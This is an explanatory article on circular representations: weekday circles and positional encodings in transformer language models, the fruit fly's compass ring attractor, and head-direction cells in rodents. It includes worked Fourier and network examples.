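# Circular and Periodic Representations in Transformers and Ring Attractors in Brains

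## How a pattern of activity can stand for an angle

A circular code is a set of activity patterns that forms a closed loop, with one point on the loop for each value of a variable that wraps around, such as compass direction or the day of the week. Neuroscientists have found circular codes in the brains of insects and rodents. More recently, researchers have found them in artificial neural networks that were not designed to have them.

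Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, fixed a fruit fly's head under a microscope and let the fly walk on a floating ball. They saw a single peak of activity, or bump, on a ring-shaped structure in the middle of its brain, and the bump moved around the ring as the fly turned. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two language models trained to predict the next piece of text. Such a model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and in a suitable two-dimensional view of those lists, the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order. The days form seven separate clusters, and Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little sign that the arcs between them stand for anything.

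A fly tracking its heading as it walks and a language model predicting text share almost no machinery, yet both form circular representations. This is partly because of what representing an angle requires.

### Why one number is not enough

The simplest way to record a direction is as a number of degrees from 0 to 360, but directions just either side of north get very different numbers. A small turn across north can change the number from 359 to 1, and the average of those two numbers is 180, which is due south.

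However the scale is labelled, a single unit's activity must either jump at some angle or be the same for two different directions. If it varies smoothly with the angle, it has to return to its starting value after a full turn, and on the way back it passes through values it has already taken.

Two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, are enough to represent an angle θ. The point (cos θ, sin θ) traces a circle of radius 1 as θ runs from 0 to 360 degrees, and no two directions share a point. If two angles differ by Δ, the distance between their points is 2 sin(Δ/2), which depends only on Δ. A difference of one degree therefore gives a distance of about 0.017 everywhere, including between 359 and 0 degrees. Averaging the points for 359 and 1 degrees gives a point just inside the circle, in the direction of 0 degrees. *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit* (Vilimelis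 Aceituno, Dall'Osto and colleagues, 2024) gives as its first requirement that activity encoding a heading should have the topology of a circle, to prevent discontinuities.

### Cosine tuning and narrower bumps

Brains use many neurons together to represent an angle. A neuron sends its signals as brief electrical pulses, and researchers usually describe its activity by its firing rate, the number of pulses per second. A tuning curve gives the firing rate for each value of some variable, and the angle at which the curve peaks is the neuron's preferred angle. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) starts with two neurons whose sinusoidal tuning curves are a quarter of a cycle apart. If one firing rate is plotted against the other, their joint activity traces a circle as the angle changes. If the curves are shifted further apart, the circle flattens into an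 ellipse.

The circle survives with any larger number of units N, as long as their preferred angles φₙ are evenly spread. Suppose that unit n has the activity

aₙ(θ) = cos(θ − φₙ) = cos θ cos φₙ + sin θ sin φₙ,

measured relative to a baseline, since real firing rates cannot be negative. The numbers cos φₙ stay the same as the animal turns. They form one fixed pattern across the population, the numbers sin φₙ form another, and the two patterns are at right angles and equally long. The activity of the whole population is cos θ times the first pattern plus sin θ times the second. In the N-dimensional space that has one axis for each unit, the activity therefore stays in a single plane and moves round a flat circle in it. A hundred such units carry the same two coordinates as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), only with more protection against noise in any one of them.

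One can read the angle back by drawing an arrow for each unit in its preferred direction, scaling the arrow by the unit's activity, and adding the arrows up. The sum points along θ. Seelig and Jayaraman decoded the fly's heading this way from 16 wedges of the ring.

Many tuning curves are narrower than a cosine. The fly's bump is about 82 degrees wide at half its height, whereas a cosine raised to rest on zero is 180 degrees wide there. The tool for describing narrower curves is the Fourier component, a sine and cosine pair of one frequency. Any reasonable function on a circle is a sum of such components, and for a symmetric tuning curve f the sum is

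f(θ − φₙ) = f₀ + f₁ cos(θ − φₙ) + f₂ cos 2(θ − φₙ) + f₃ cos 3(θ − φₙ) + …

The constant f₀ shifts the loop without changing its shape, and the f₁ term gives the flat circle from before. The f₂ term splits into two more fixed patterns, so with enough units it adds two dimensions, in which the activity goes around twice for each full turn of θ. The f₃ term adds another two dimensions. The activity still traces one closed loop, but the loop no longer lies in a plane. Neuroscientists call such a curve or surface of activity patterns a manifold.

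The loop bends more when the tuning is narrower. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, consider bell-shaped (Gaussian) tuning curves with width σ, expressed as a fraction of the full circle. They find that the variance of the population's activity along component k is proportional to exp(−4π²σ²k²). For σ = 0.2, or 72 degrees, the second component has less than 1% of the variance of the first, and the loop is nearly flat. For σ = 0.075, or 27 degrees, the second has about half the variance of the first and the third about a sixth. The number of dimensions needed to capture a fixed share of the variance grows as 1/σ. *Encoding of interdependent features of head direction and angular head velocity* (2025) reports the same trend in an artificial network, where units tuned to head direction were sorted by tuning width into seven groups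 of 11 and the narrower groups had higher effective dimensionality.

The bending changes which angles are easy to tell apart. Kriegeskorte and Wei give the example of neurons tuned to the orientation of an edge. If the tuning is narrow, edges 30 degrees apart may excite entirely different neurons, so their activity patterns are as far apart as those for edges 90 degrees apart. Wider tuning makes the two groups of neurons overlap, which brings the patterns for edges 30 degrees apart much closer together.

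The geometry of a code does not fix its tuning curves, however. Rotating the whole loop rigidly in activity space preserves every distance within it, but because each unit is one axis of that space, each unit's tuning curve becomes a mixture of the old ones. A set of bumps and a set of Fourier components can therefore describe the same code using different axes. Each axis might have a bump at its own preferred angle, or, after a rotation, a sine or cosine of one frequency. Neuroscientists often plot bumps and people who study language models often plot waves, but this difference alone does not show that the codes are different.

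A higher component is ambiguous by itself. The second, for instance, has the same value at 0 and 180 degrees. Several components together can still identify a single value, even for quantities that do not wrap around, such as whole numbers. A periodic code does this by combining components that repeat at fixed intervals, such as every 2, 5 or 10 numbers.

### Coupling that depends only on distance

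Fourier components also arise for a reason unrelated to tuning curves. If N units lie on a ring and the strength of the coupling between any two depends only on the distance between them, not on where they lie, the coupling has translation symmetry. The matrix of coupling strengths, with one row and one column for each unit, is then circulant, which means that each row is a copy of the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front.

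An eigenvector of a matrix is a pattern that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are always Fourier components, whatever the strengths are. To see why, take a wave cos kφ that goes k times round the ring, and a coupling of strength c between units that lie an angle δ apart. The unit at φ then receives

c cos k(φ + δ) + c cos k(φ − δ) = 2c cos(kδ) cos kφ,

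which is the original wave multiplied by a number that does not depend on φ. Couplings at other distances each multiply the wave by some other number, and the numbers add up to the eigenvalue. The same steps work for sin kφ and give the same eigenvalue.

A ring of six units is small enough to check by hand. Each unit is coupled with strength 1 to its two neighbours, which lie 60 degrees away, and to no other unit. The eigenvalues of the coupling matrix are 2cos(60k degrees) for k = 0 to 5, which equal 2, 1, −1, −2, −1 and 1.

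| k | Eigenvalue | Patterns over the six units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 5 | 1 | cosine: 1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½; sine: 0, 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87 |
| 2 and 4 | −1 | cosine: 1, −½, −½, 1, −½, −½; sine: 0, 0.87, −0.87, 0, 0.87, −0.87 |
| 3 | −2 | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 |

In the cosine pattern for k = 1, each unit's value equals the sum of its two neighbours' values. For example, the unit at 1 has neighbours at ½ and ½, and the next unit, at ½, has neighbours at 1 and −½. k = 1 and k = 5 form a pair because five waves sampled at six points give the same values as one wave running the other way.

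Any mixture of a cosine and a sine with the same eigenvalue is also an eigenvector with that eigenvalue. In the right proportions, the mixture is the original wave shifted around the ring, so the matrix rescales the wave by the same factor wherever its peak lies. Each pair of equal eigenvalues therefore gives a circle of patterns that differ only in where the wave peaks.

The same algebra applies whatever the units are and whatever couples them. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues apply it to a matrix of connection strengths between compass neurons. De and Chaudhuri apply it to a matrix of covariances between neurons, whose eigenvalues are the variances given above. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) applies it to words. Its matrix records how often two months appear near each other in text, compared with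 chance, and predicts that the vectors a model learns for the months form a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries, which give other shapes, such as a sphere for the positions of celestial objects.

An appendix to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model counts characters, also relates bumps to waves. It starts from a circulant matrix of similarities in which each item resembles only its near neighbours. The most faithful way to represent the items in fewer dimensions is to drop the smallest Fourier terms, which adds ripples on either side of the narrow peak of similarity. The model's representations of character counts show similar ripples.

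Real rings are less regular than a ring of six identical units. When the preferred angles are unevenly spaced, the matrix is no longer exactly circulant, but according to De and Chaudhuri's analysis, the Fourier transform still gives its eigenvalues approximately.

### Circular codes and ring attractors

A code is circular if its activity traces a loop, regardless of what keeps the activity there. For example, a group of neurons might respond only to the sight of a compass needle. Their joint activity would trace a loop as the needle turns, but it wouldn't stay on the loop in the dark, because only the visual input kept it there.

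An attractor is a set of states to which a system returns after a small disturbance. A recurrent network, whose units feed back on each other, can have attractors that persist without outside input. A ring attractor is a recurrent network whose stable states form a closed loop, so it can hold any angle without input.

The ring of six comes close to being one. In the simplest model, activity leaks away at a steady rate while the couplings feed it back, and a pattern with eigenvalue λ grows or shrinks at the rate λ − 1. The k = 1 pair has eigenvalue 1, so leak and feedback cancel and a single wave stays wherever it is. But the uniform pattern has eigenvalue 2 and grows without limit. If every unit also inhibits every unit, itself included, with strength 1/3, the eigenvalue of the uniform pattern drops from 2 to 0. The other eigenvalues stay the same, because the positive and negative parts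 of every other wave cancel. Everything except the single wave then dies out. The height of the wave can still drift, and holding it steady requires units whose response saturates.

Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, give these ingredients in general form: excitation between near neighbours with broader inhibition, a mechanism that keeps activity bounded, and a continuous symmetry in the connections. The symmetry is fragile, and if it is disrupted enough, the ring breaks up into separate stable points.

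*Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* (Chen, Hua and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a working ring attractor, distortions of the bump's shape fade, but shifts in its position along the ring persist. Because shifts persist, the network can store a new angle, but errors can also build up.

A loop in recorded activity is therefore weak evidence for a ring attractor. Khona and Fiete point out that a simple input can produce a simple shape, and that a one-way projection from another region can even make disturbances vanish quickly, as an attractor would. They consider it essential to test whether the same states and the same relations between cells persist across a wide range of conditions, including sleep and the removal of any input that carries the angle.

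### Transformers

The language models with weekday circles are transformers rather than recurrent networks. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, often thousands of numbers long, for each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer reads the vector at every position and adds its result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream.

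A layer usually consists of attention followed by a small feedforward network. Attention moves information between positions. It compares a "query" vector from one position with "key" vectors from the positions available to it, and copies more information from those that match well. The feedforward network then works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Within one pass, information moves only forward through the layers. To write a longer text, the model adds the chosen token to the input and makes another pass. The weekday circle is a circular code in the residual stream, and its shape doesn't imply that the model has a ring attractor.

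Engineers have also built some circles into transformers. Attention by itself captures little or no information about word order, so most designs supply position separately. The original transformer of 2017 added sines and cosines of each token's position, at many frequencies, to the token's vector. Many later models use rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in the query and key vectors by angles proportional to the token's position. When attention compares a query with a key, one rotation is subtracted from the other, so the encoding's effect on the match depends only on the distance between the tokens.

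Sinusoidal and rotary encodings are Fourier components by design, so finding them in a model doesn't show what training produces. GPT-2's position vectors are more informative because they are ordinary parameters that training could set to any values. They form a helix, which looks like a circle from one end. Engels and colleagues credit this finding to earlier work by Yedidia. The circle of weekdays also comes from training.

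## The fruit fly's compass neurons

In the fruit fly, the evidence for a ring attractor includes much more than a loop in recorded activity. Researchers can watch the bump, use light to create a bump at a new place, and trace the connections between the cells that carry it. These cells are called compass neurons, or EPG neurons. Each has its input branches in one wedge of the ellipsoid body, where the bump appears, and together the wedges form the ring.

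### The bump in light and darkness

Seelig and Jayaraman used flies whose compass neurons made GCaMP6f, a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters an active neuron. A two-photon microscope, which scans living tissue with an infrared laser, recorded the glow about eight times a second. A curved screen of small lights covered most of the fly's field of view. As the fly turned the ball with its legs, the picture on the screen rotated, much as the surroundings would for a fly turning freely.

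When the screen showed a single bright stripe, the bump followed it. The angle between bump and stripe differed from fly to fly, and sometimes from one trial to the next, so no wedge stands permanently for one direction. A scene with several stripes produced a single bump of nearly the same width, 85 degrees compared with 82 for one stripe. The bump therefore isn't a picture of the scene, which would have been wider and more complicated. Two identical stripes also gave one bump, which occasionally switched its alignment.

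In these experiments, the stripe and the fly's own movement usually gave the same information about the fly's heading. To separate the two cues, Seelig and Jayaraman abruptly moved the stripe by 60 or 120 degrees, and the bump generally moved to match, though sometimes slowly. They also changed how far the picture rotated for a given turn of the ball, and in almost all cases the bump followed the picture's rotation rather than the ball's.

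In complete darkness, the bump still formed and followed the fly's turns. This is path integration, in which an animal updates its estimate of direction by adding up its own movements. Errors accumulated, and the bump did not follow very small or slow turns. Part of the error may come from the apparatus, because a tethered fly on a ball may misjudge how far it has turned.

When a fly stood still in the dark, the network had no visual or movement cues to the bump's correct position. Across 499 such pauses, averaging 6.7 seconds, the bump restarted close to its old position on average, with a standard deviation of about 44 degrees. The network sometimes kept the heading for more than 30 seconds, about a hundred times longer than the indicator's slow fading could explain. Even when the glow had become faint, the bump reappeared in the expected wedges once the fly moved again.

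This is how a ring attractor would behave, but Seelig and Jayaraman pointed out that individual cells might also keep themselves active by some internal mechanism. They did not yet know how the compass neurons affected one another.

### How a ring of neurons holds one bump

Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, write the standard model for N neurons with evenly spaced preferred angles φ. Leaving out turning for the moment, it is

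τ dhⱼ/dt = −hⱼ + c + (1/N) Σₖ [J₀ + J₁ cos(φⱼ − φₖ)] rₖ, with rₖ = max(hₖ, 0).

Here hⱼ is the drive to neuron j and rₖ is the firing rate of neuron k, which is zero whenever its drive is negative. The drive decays over a time τ, and c is a constant input that every neuron receives. The negative number J₀ makes all neurons inhibit one another equally. The positive number J₁ adds excitation between neurons with similar preferred angles and further inhibition between neurons with opposite ones.

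To see why only one bump survives, expand the cosine. The J₁ part of the sum becomes

(J₁/N) [cos φⱼ Σₖ rₖ cos φₖ + sin φⱼ Σₖ rₖ sin φₖ].

The two sums are the components of the population's summed arrow, whose direction gives the heading. If that arrow points along ψ, the steady drive is A + B cos(φⱼ − ψ), which has a single peak. The threshold silences neurons far from the peak, leaving one arc active. The arrows of two equal bumps on opposite sides of the ring would cancel, so neither bump would receive tuned excitation. If one is slightly larger, the total arrow points towards it, and the coupling strengthens it while weakening the other. Inhibition grows with total activity, which limits the surviving bump's growth.

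The number of peaks depends on the shape of the coupling. Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Equilibrium States and Their Stability in the Head-Direction Ring Network*, prove that the steady drive contains only Fourier components that are also in the coupling. When they add a cos 2(φⱼ − φₖ) term to the coupling, the ring can also hold two opposite peaks. In their simulations, the same network settled into one peak or two depending on its initial state.

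Wang and Zhang also show why every position on a continuous ring is equally stable. The coupling depends only on differences between preferred angles, so rotating the whole pattern leaves the equation unchanged, and every rotated copy of a steady bump is also steady. For symmetric coupling and firing rates that saturate, they construct an energy that can only fall as the activity changes. All the rotated copies have the same energy, like points on the level floor of a circular valley. Activity pushed off the floor rolls back down, but no slope moves it along the floor.

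### Moving the bump

To be useful, the bump has to move when the animal turns. The usual solution adds two populations of shift neurons. Each receives a copy of the bump and sends it back to the ring shifted by an angle δ, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The two copies balance while the fly walks straight. During a turn, one population fires more and the other less, and this imbalance moves the bump around the ring.

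If u is the imbalance, which grows with turning speed, and Δ is the difference between two preferred angles, the two populations together contribute a coupling proportional to

(1 + u) cos(Δ − δ) + (1 − u) cos(Δ + δ) = 2 cos δ cos Δ + 2u sin δ sin Δ.

The cos Δ term only adds to the existing excitation. The sin Δ term excites neurons on one side of the bump and inhibits those on the other, and it vanishes when u is zero. Noorman and colleagues summarize the effect of both populations as an extra coupling v sin(φⱼ − φₖ), where v is turning speed.

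A ring of eight neurons shows the arithmetic. Let their preferred angles be 22.5, 67.5, 112.5 degrees and so on, and let J₁ = 4, J₀ = −3.06, c = 1 and τ = 0.1 seconds. A bump centred on 0 degrees, with drive cos φ, is steady. The firing rates add up to 2.61, so the uniform inhibition is −3.06 × 2.61/8, or −1, which cancels c. The neuron at 22.5 degrees also receives

(4/8) × (0.92 × 1 + 0.38 × 0.71 + 0.92 × 0.71 + 0.38 × 0) = 0.92

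from the four active neurons, exactly enough to replace what leaks away.

The fly now turns with v = 1 for 0.04 seconds. The extra coupling gives each neuron a push of ¼ sin φ. Because 0.04 seconds is 0.4τ, each neuron's drive changes by 0.4 times its push.

| Preferred angle | Drive before | Rate before | Push | Drive after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5° | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
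| 67.5° | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 112.5° | −0.38 | 0 | 0.23 | −0.29 | 0 |
| 157.5° | −0.92 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.89 | 0 |
| 202.5° | −0.92 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.96 | 0 |
| 247.5° | −0.38 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.48 | 0 |
| 292.5° | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.23 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 337.5° | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.10 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The arrows of the four active neurons now add up to 2.00 along 0 degrees and 0.20 along 90 degrees, so the bump points to 5.7 degrees. The rates still add up to 2.61, so the inhibition hasn't changed. If the fly stops turning now, input from the other neurons keeps each neuron's drive exactly the same, so the bump stays at 5.7 degrees, between the preferred angles of two neurons.

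### Creating a bump with light

The model predicts that an artificial bump will displace the existing one and then persist. Kim, Rouault and colleagues tested this in tethered flying flies in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017). Besides the calcium indicator, the flies' compass neurons carried CsChrimson, a channel that makes a neuron fire when light strikes it. Controlling neurons with light in this way is called optogenetics. A laser stimulated a small patch of the ellipsoid body for about one second.

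As a new bump grew at the patch, the old one faded in place. When the stimulation ended, the new bump settled at a natural height, then either stayed where it was for several seconds or drifted slowly away. So the network was holding an angle that had not come from the fly's eyes or movements. In a version with a visible stripe, moving the bump also made the flies turn more than in control periods.

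These results count against several alternatives. When Kim and colleagues stimulated two places at once, holding one at a fixed laser power and raising the other, they could always suppress activity at the fixed place. This suggests that neurons suppress each other, rather than that a strong bump merely blocks sensory input to the rest of the ring. A simple winner-take-all network also has mutual suppression, but it has no special links between neighbours, so noise would make its bump vanish and reappear at random distant places. The observed bump instead drifted gradually, which also makes it unlikely that each cell was only sustaining its own activity, or that the bump was a fading trace of something the fly had seen.

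Kim and colleagues compared two kinds of ring attractor, one with the cosine coupling J₀ + J₁ cos(φⱼ − φₖ) and one with excitation only between close neighbours and equal inhibition everywhere. Both can hold a bump 90 degrees wide, but they respond differently to a sudden input elsewhere on the ring. When the stripe on the screen jumped by 60 to 150 degrees, the bump tended to slide after short jumps and to jump after long ones. The bump can slide or jump in either model, but in the cosine model a narrow input makes it jump only if the input is strong enough to more than double the bump's height. The required strength rises with the input's distance from the bump.

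Kim and colleagues measured how strong an input a jump requires by stimulating one 22.5-degree wedge and then another, 90 or 180 degrees away. The laser power needed for a jump did not differ significantly between the two distances, and the input it produced was weaker than the cosine model requires. Both findings fit narrow excitation better. The evidence from the moving stripe is less decisive, because the cosine model could also reproduce the proportion of jumps under different assumptions about how visual input varies.

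The same study found that in darkness the bump persisted during tethered flight but seldom followed the fly's attempted turns. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because tethering removes the normal signals from the halteres, small organs that sense rotation during flight.

### The wiring

Researchers have traced a connectome, a map of a fly's neurons and the synapses between them, by imaging thin slices of its brain with an electron microscope. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues, 2021) describes loops of connections between the compass neurons and other cells that link the ellipsoid body to the protocerebral bridge, a handlebar-shaped structure. The pattern of connections is consistent all the way around the ellipsoid body, but the bridge has two ends, which could leave a gap in the ring. Two other cell types connect only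 at the edges of the network and may close this gap.

The map also contains the displaced connections that the model needs. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes*, a 2024 modelling study, gives a simplified account of this wiring. The ellipsoid body has eight tiles, and compass neurons in each tile excite shift neurons, or PEN neurons, in both halves of the bridge. The shift neurons project back to the ellipsoid body, where those from the right half of the bridge connect one tile anticlockwise of where the signal began and those from the left half connect one tile clockwise. One tile covers 45 degrees, which is the displacement δ in the formula above.

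Experiments on living flies support this role. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (Turner-Evans et al., 2017) showed how signals about turning speed act through this loop to move the bump in darkness. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (Green, Adachi et al., 2017) found that the compass needs the shift neurons to track heading properly in the dark, and that stimulating them moves the bump in a predictable direction.

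The source of the broad inhibition is less certain. *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* (2023) compares models in which ring neurons provide it with models in which Δ7 neurons in the bridge do. Ring neurons also bring visual signals into the ellipsoid body.

Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues argue that the coupling should follow a single cosine because this keeps the heading signal strongest relative to noise. Each time activity passes through the connections, the variance of its noise is multiplied by the sum of the squared weights, which equals the total squared strength of the coupling's Fourier components. A component that carries the heading must have a strength of exactly 1 to persist. Any other component only passes on noise, so its best strength is zero. Using two components for the heading would let through more noise, and because activity is limited, the signal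 would be weaker relative to that noise.

To test this, they counted the shortest paths from one compass neuron to another through the other cells of the circuit, then subtracted the number of inhibitory paths from the number of excitatory ones. They took the locust's wiring from earlier work. The table shows the net count at each angular distance alongside the value of the best-fitting cosine, −1 + 2.91 cos Δ.

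| Distance round the ring | Net paths in the locust | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 1.9 |
| 45° | 1 | 1.1 |
| 90° | −1 | −1.0 |
| 135° | −3 | −3.1 |
| 180° | −4 | −3.9 |

The match is very close, but the comparison treats every path as equally strong. For the fruit fly, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues had counts of individual synapses, totaling 129,473 among 152 neurons. The resulting profile is noisy. Bell-shaped curves fit it better than a cosine does, but their width is an extra adjustable parameter, and the cosine scores better after a standard penalty for that parameter. When the width is fixed to match the cosine, the bell-shaped curves and the cosine fit almost equally well.

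The fly's synapse counts therefore can't settle the disagreement with Kim and colleagues, who inferred narrow excitation from how the bump moved. The bump's narrowness can't settle it either, because strong cosine coupling with a threshold also produces a narrow bump. Both accounts have excitation nearby and inhibition far away, but they differ on how excitation falls off with distance.

Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues also simulated how a brain might learn such precise weights. Their learning rule strengthens connections between neurons that are active together while limiting the total strength. As an input repeatedly moved a bump of activity around the ring, the weights grew from zero into a cosine, and they recovered after random damage. If brains learn this way, genes would not have to specify the strength of every connection.

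The eight columns may also have a developmental explanation. Repeated cell division easily produces powers of two, and eight is the smallest power of two for which pure cosine coupling works. With four neurons, those 90 degrees apart have no connection, so the ring splits into two independent pairs. But Noorman and colleagues found that a ring of four neurons can work when uniform inhibition links all of them, which weakens this explanation.

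*The head direction circuit of two insect species* (Pisokas, Heinze and Webb, 2020) reports simulations in which both the fruit fly's and the locust's wiring could act as a ring attractor. The fly's circuit responded faster to turns, while the locust's tolerated more noise.

The circuits that use the compass may also vary. In *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, Mitchell and Webb (2026) studied how insects steer by comparing their current heading with a desired one. They used the fly's anatomy and physiology to derive five rules for building such a circuit. Many different wirings, including irregular ones, satisfy these rules, so different species could steer in the same way with different connections.

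### Can so few neurons hold any angle?

The argument that every bump position is equally stable relies on the ring being continuous. A ring of eight neurons looks the same only after a rotation by a multiple of 45 degrees, so the bump could be stable at eight angles and unstable between them. Theorists therefore expected the bump in a small ring to drift to one of a few stable angles when the fly stood still, stay still during slow turns, and follow faster turns at an uneven speed.

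Noorman and colleagues looked for these signs in ten flies walking in darkness. They found no sign that the bump drifted towards a fixed set of angles, and the distribution of drift during pauses peaked sharply at zero. In several flies, the bump also moved at a consistent speed around the whole ring. But calcium imaging is slow and noisy, and tracking varied from fly to fly, so these recordings are good evidence of how well the compass can perform but weaker evidence against small irregularities.

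The mathematical answer is that a small ring can have a perfectly level floor if J₁ has the right value. As long as the same neurons stay active, the threshold plays no part and the equations are linear. A small shift of the bump neither grows nor fades if

(J₁/N) Σₖ sin²(φₖ − ψ) = 1,

where the sum runs over the active neurons. For four active neurons spaced 45 degrees apart, the squared sines add up to 2 wherever the bump is centred. With N = 8, the condition gives J₁ = 4, the value in the worked example. As the bump moves on, one neuron falls silent at the trailing edge exactly when another becomes active at the leading edge. The ring attractor thus consists of short stretches, one for each set of active neurons, joined end to end.

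Noorman and colleagues prove that a ring of N neurons has N − 3 such values of J₁. For a ring of eight, their formula gives five values: about 27.3, 8, 4, 2.67 and 2.16, for bumps two, three, four, five and six neurons wide, respectively.

Between these values the dips and ridges return. Suppose J₁ in the worked example were 5 instead of 4, with the inhibition adjusted to keep the bump's height steady. By the paper's equations, the point midway between two neurons becomes a ridge, and a bump near it moves away at a rate of 2.5 per second. Each neuron's preferred angle becomes a dip, which the bump approaches at a rate of 3.75 per second. A bump left at 5.7 degrees would slide to within about one degree of 22.5 degrees in roughly a second, and the network would lose its record of the small turn.

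The range of J₁ that keeps drift below a given limit grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N, and so does the ring's resistance to noise. Even in a large ring, though, random differences between synapses can make some positions of the activity bump more stable than others, so the bump drifts toward them.

It is unclear whether the fly relies on such precise tuning. A learning rule like the one Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues simulated might produce this tuning, but they did not test their rule in the threshold network that Noorman and colleagues analysed. The bump drifted less in real flies than the model predicts for a small, noisy ring. Noorman and colleagues suggest that properties of individual neurons, which the model leaves out, may help hold the bump in place.

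## Head-direction cells in rodents

The evidence for a ring attractor in rodents comes mostly from recording many head-direction cells at once and studying their joint activity. Nobody has mapped the connections between these cells as researchers have for the fly, and the cells are not known to sit in a physical ring.

James Ranck reported the first head-direction cells in 1984, in a part of the rat's cortex called the postsubiculum, and Taube, Muller and Ranck described them in detail in 1990. A head-direction cell fires most when the animal's head points in one particular direction, wherever the animal is and whatever it is doing. *A minimalistic representation model for head direction system* (2024) describes the typical tuning curve as roughly Gaussian. In the mid-1990s, Skaggs and colleagues and, separately, Kechen Zhang proposed that these cells form a ring attractor. The ring in their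 models is a pattern of connections, so cells that are neighbours on the ring need not be close together in the brain. In the model by Skaggs and colleagues, separate cells driven by turning move the bump of activity around the ring, much as the fly's shift neurons do. Zhang's model moves the bump by adding an asymmetric component to the connections between cells.

### Finding the ring without measuring the head

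Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) tested ring attractor models by looking for a ring in the recorded activity alone, and compared it with the measured head angle only afterwards. Sorting the activity by head angle first would not have tested the models. The average activity at each angle, plotted from 0 to 360 degrees, ends where it began, so it forms a closed curve whatever the cells are doing.

Chaudhuri and colleagues used recordings from seven mice that Peyrache, Lacroix and colleagues (2015) made for *Internally organized mechanisms of the head direction sense*. The mice foraged in an open arena and slept before or after. The electrodes were in the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus, which passes the direction signal to the postsubiculum. The sessions that allowed good decoding had 9 to 50 neurons. Chaudhuri and colleagues kept every thalamic cell, including those with no clear tuning.

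At each moment, the firing rates of N cells give one point in an N-dimensional space, and a whole session gives a cloud of points. Persistent homology counts the loops in such a cloud and measures the range of scales over which each one persists. It revealed one loop that persisted over a wide range of scales and no sign of a more complicated shape such as a doughnut. The loop was strongly bent, and standard linear methods often failed to detect it.

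Chaudhuri and colleagues then fitted a curve to the cloud. They first simplified it, usually to three dimensions, with a method called Isomap, which tries to preserve distances measured along the cloud. They placed 12 points at the centres of clusters in the data, joined them with straight segments into a closed loop, and moved the points to make this product as small as possible:

(sum of the distances from the data points to the loop) × (length of the loop).

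The second factor reduces how much the loop twists to fit noise. They measured position on the loop with a coordinate α, the distance along the loop from an arbitrary starting point, rescaled so that one circuit is 360 degrees. They assigned each moment's activity the α of the nearest point on the loop.

Comparing α with the head angle from the cameras required choosing a zero point and a direction of rotation. With no other adjustment, the two matched closely. Most of the further analysis used the three mice with typical errors below half a radian (about 29 degrees), so the best figures come from these mice. Tuning curves calculated from α captured about 71% of the variance of those calculated from the measured angle.

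Some of the mismatch between α and the measured head angle probably came from the mouse rather than the method. In one session, α accounted for about 94% of the covariance between cells, compared with about 75% for the measured head angle, so the cells' activity tended to follow α when the two disagreed. The mouse's internal estimate might have been wrong, or it might have led or lagged the head's movement.

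The ring also seems to account for nearly all the structure in the cells' activity. At least five variables change as a mouse forages: two coordinates of position, head direction, running speed and turning speed. But when Chaudhuri and colleagues simulated cells tuned only to α, with independent noise, the simulated cloud was about as thick as the real one. Any other signal in the waking thalamic cells must therefore have been small compared with their noise.

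*Manifold GPLVMs for discovering non-Euclidean latent structure in neural data* applied a different method to 29 neurons from the same set of recordings, and again compared an inferred angle with the true one. The method assumes that the hidden variable is circular, so this comparison tests the inferred angle but not whether the ring exists.

### Tests of a continuous attractor

Khona and Fiete list four tests of neural activity. The states should occupy few dimensions, activity should return to them after a disturbance, and the same set of states should appear across very different conditions. In a network that integrates movement, equal changes in the variable should also correspond to equal distances along the manifold. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that a speed signal should push the activity along the manifold. Khona and Fiete count symmetrical wiring as further support, but that evidence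 isn't available here.

The thalamic ring clearly passes the test of few dimensions. It also passes the test of equal spacing, because α measures length along the loop and matched the head angle without any stretching. An integrator needs equal spacing so that the same turning signal moves its estimate by the same angle from any starting point. But equal spacing alone is weak evidence about mechanism, because any population with similar tuning curves and evenly spread preferred directions has it, including one that only responds to an outside cue.

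The simplest ring attractor in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) shows what return after a disturbance should look like. It has a distance r from the centre and an angle θ, which obey

dr/dt = r(1 − r) and dθ/dt = 0.

A state at r = 1.2 moves inwards at a speed of 0.24, and one at r = 0.8 moves outwards at 0.16. Both end up on the circle r = 1 with their angle unchanged. In a real, noisy network of this kind, states off the ring should move towards it on average, while the movements of states on the ring should average to zero.

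Chaudhuri and colleagues looked for this return to the ring during REM sleep. They divided the activity space into small boxes and averaged the velocity of all the activity passing through each box. The average velocities were larger away from the ring and pointed mostly towards it. The activity also moved sideways to some extent, so it did not always take the shortest way back.

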